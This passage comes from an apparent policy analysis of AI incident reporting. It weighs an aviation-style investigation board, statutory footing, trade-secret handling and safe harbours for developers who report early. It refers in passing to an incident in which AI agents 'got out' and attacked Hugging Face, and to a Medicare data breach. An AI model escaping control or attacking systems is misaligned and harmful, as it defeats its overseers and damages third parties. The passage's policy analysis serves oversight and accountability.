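California's recommendations would have Cal OES investigate after every emergency shutdown order. This is too narrow, because the state would issue such an order only against an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, and it is not clear that either case would have led to an order. Kara's proposal, an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss, is closer to how aviation investigations work.

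A permanent board would be expensive, would compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and might have little to do in a quiet year. But the alternative is to assemble a team after each incident, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had to work out terms, data access and methods during the investigation. A small core staff with the right to borrow experts from CAISSI would avoid most of these problems at modest cost.

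The board would need to be established by statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board was based only on an executive order, and the administration dismissed its members during an investigation. Congress can give a board duties and a budget that outlast one administration, even if a president can replace its members.

Companies also worry that a published report would reveal security flaws or the design of their models. The NTSB handles this problem by withholding trade secrets while publishing the cause. An AI board could describe how the agents got out and leave out how the model was trained. If the training was the cause, however, protecting the company's secrets would conflict with sharing the lessons that Kara wants the whole industry to have, and Congress should decide in advance which takes priority.

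### Protection for companies that report early

A developer that reports candidly gives its opponents evidence. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack in August, and California sued the company in November. Arnold and Llerena note that when reporting is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Other developers could reasonably decide to publish less.

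A safe harbour is meant to change that calculation. Kara recommends pilot schemes, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Either approach would have given the developer less to lose by reporting on 5 July, when it still hoped that the problem was fixed, and so could have produced an earlier warning about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A safe harbour could not have led OpenAI to report the Medicare breach before August, because the company had not yet noticed it, but it might have shortened the 26 days that OpenAI then took to notify Services Australia.

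Blanket immunity for companies that report incidents on time could let a company neglect its safeguards, report the resulting disaster and escape the consequences, leaving victims to bear the losses. This objection is decisive, but narrower designs for immunity exist.

For decades, aviation has offered protection to people who report their own mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still record the violation. A similar rule for AI might have protected OpenAI from a fine over the events of 5 July if it had reported them promptly. It would not have covered the decision to resume testing, or prevented Hugging Face from suing over the break-in.

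CIRCIA protects the report instead of the company, so regulators can still use the same facts if they find them elsewhere. Under a similar rule for AI developers, California could still have sued OpenAI using Hugging Face's logs and evidence from the state's own subpoenas. This is probably the better starting point, because it removes the penalty for reporting candidly without reducing a negligent company's liability.

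Because people hesitate to report mistakes to a regulator that can fine them, Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies to account. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. For AI, companies could be required to report serious events to a regulator, while engineers reported near misses to an office that cannot punish anyone.

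Protecting companies that report incidents also works better when those that stay silent risk a penalty. IAPS would add penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and use approved auditors to help detect it. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a weak deterrent for a large developer, so a safe harbour from it would add little incentive to report. California will have to raise the penalty for failing to report if it wants companies to come forward early.
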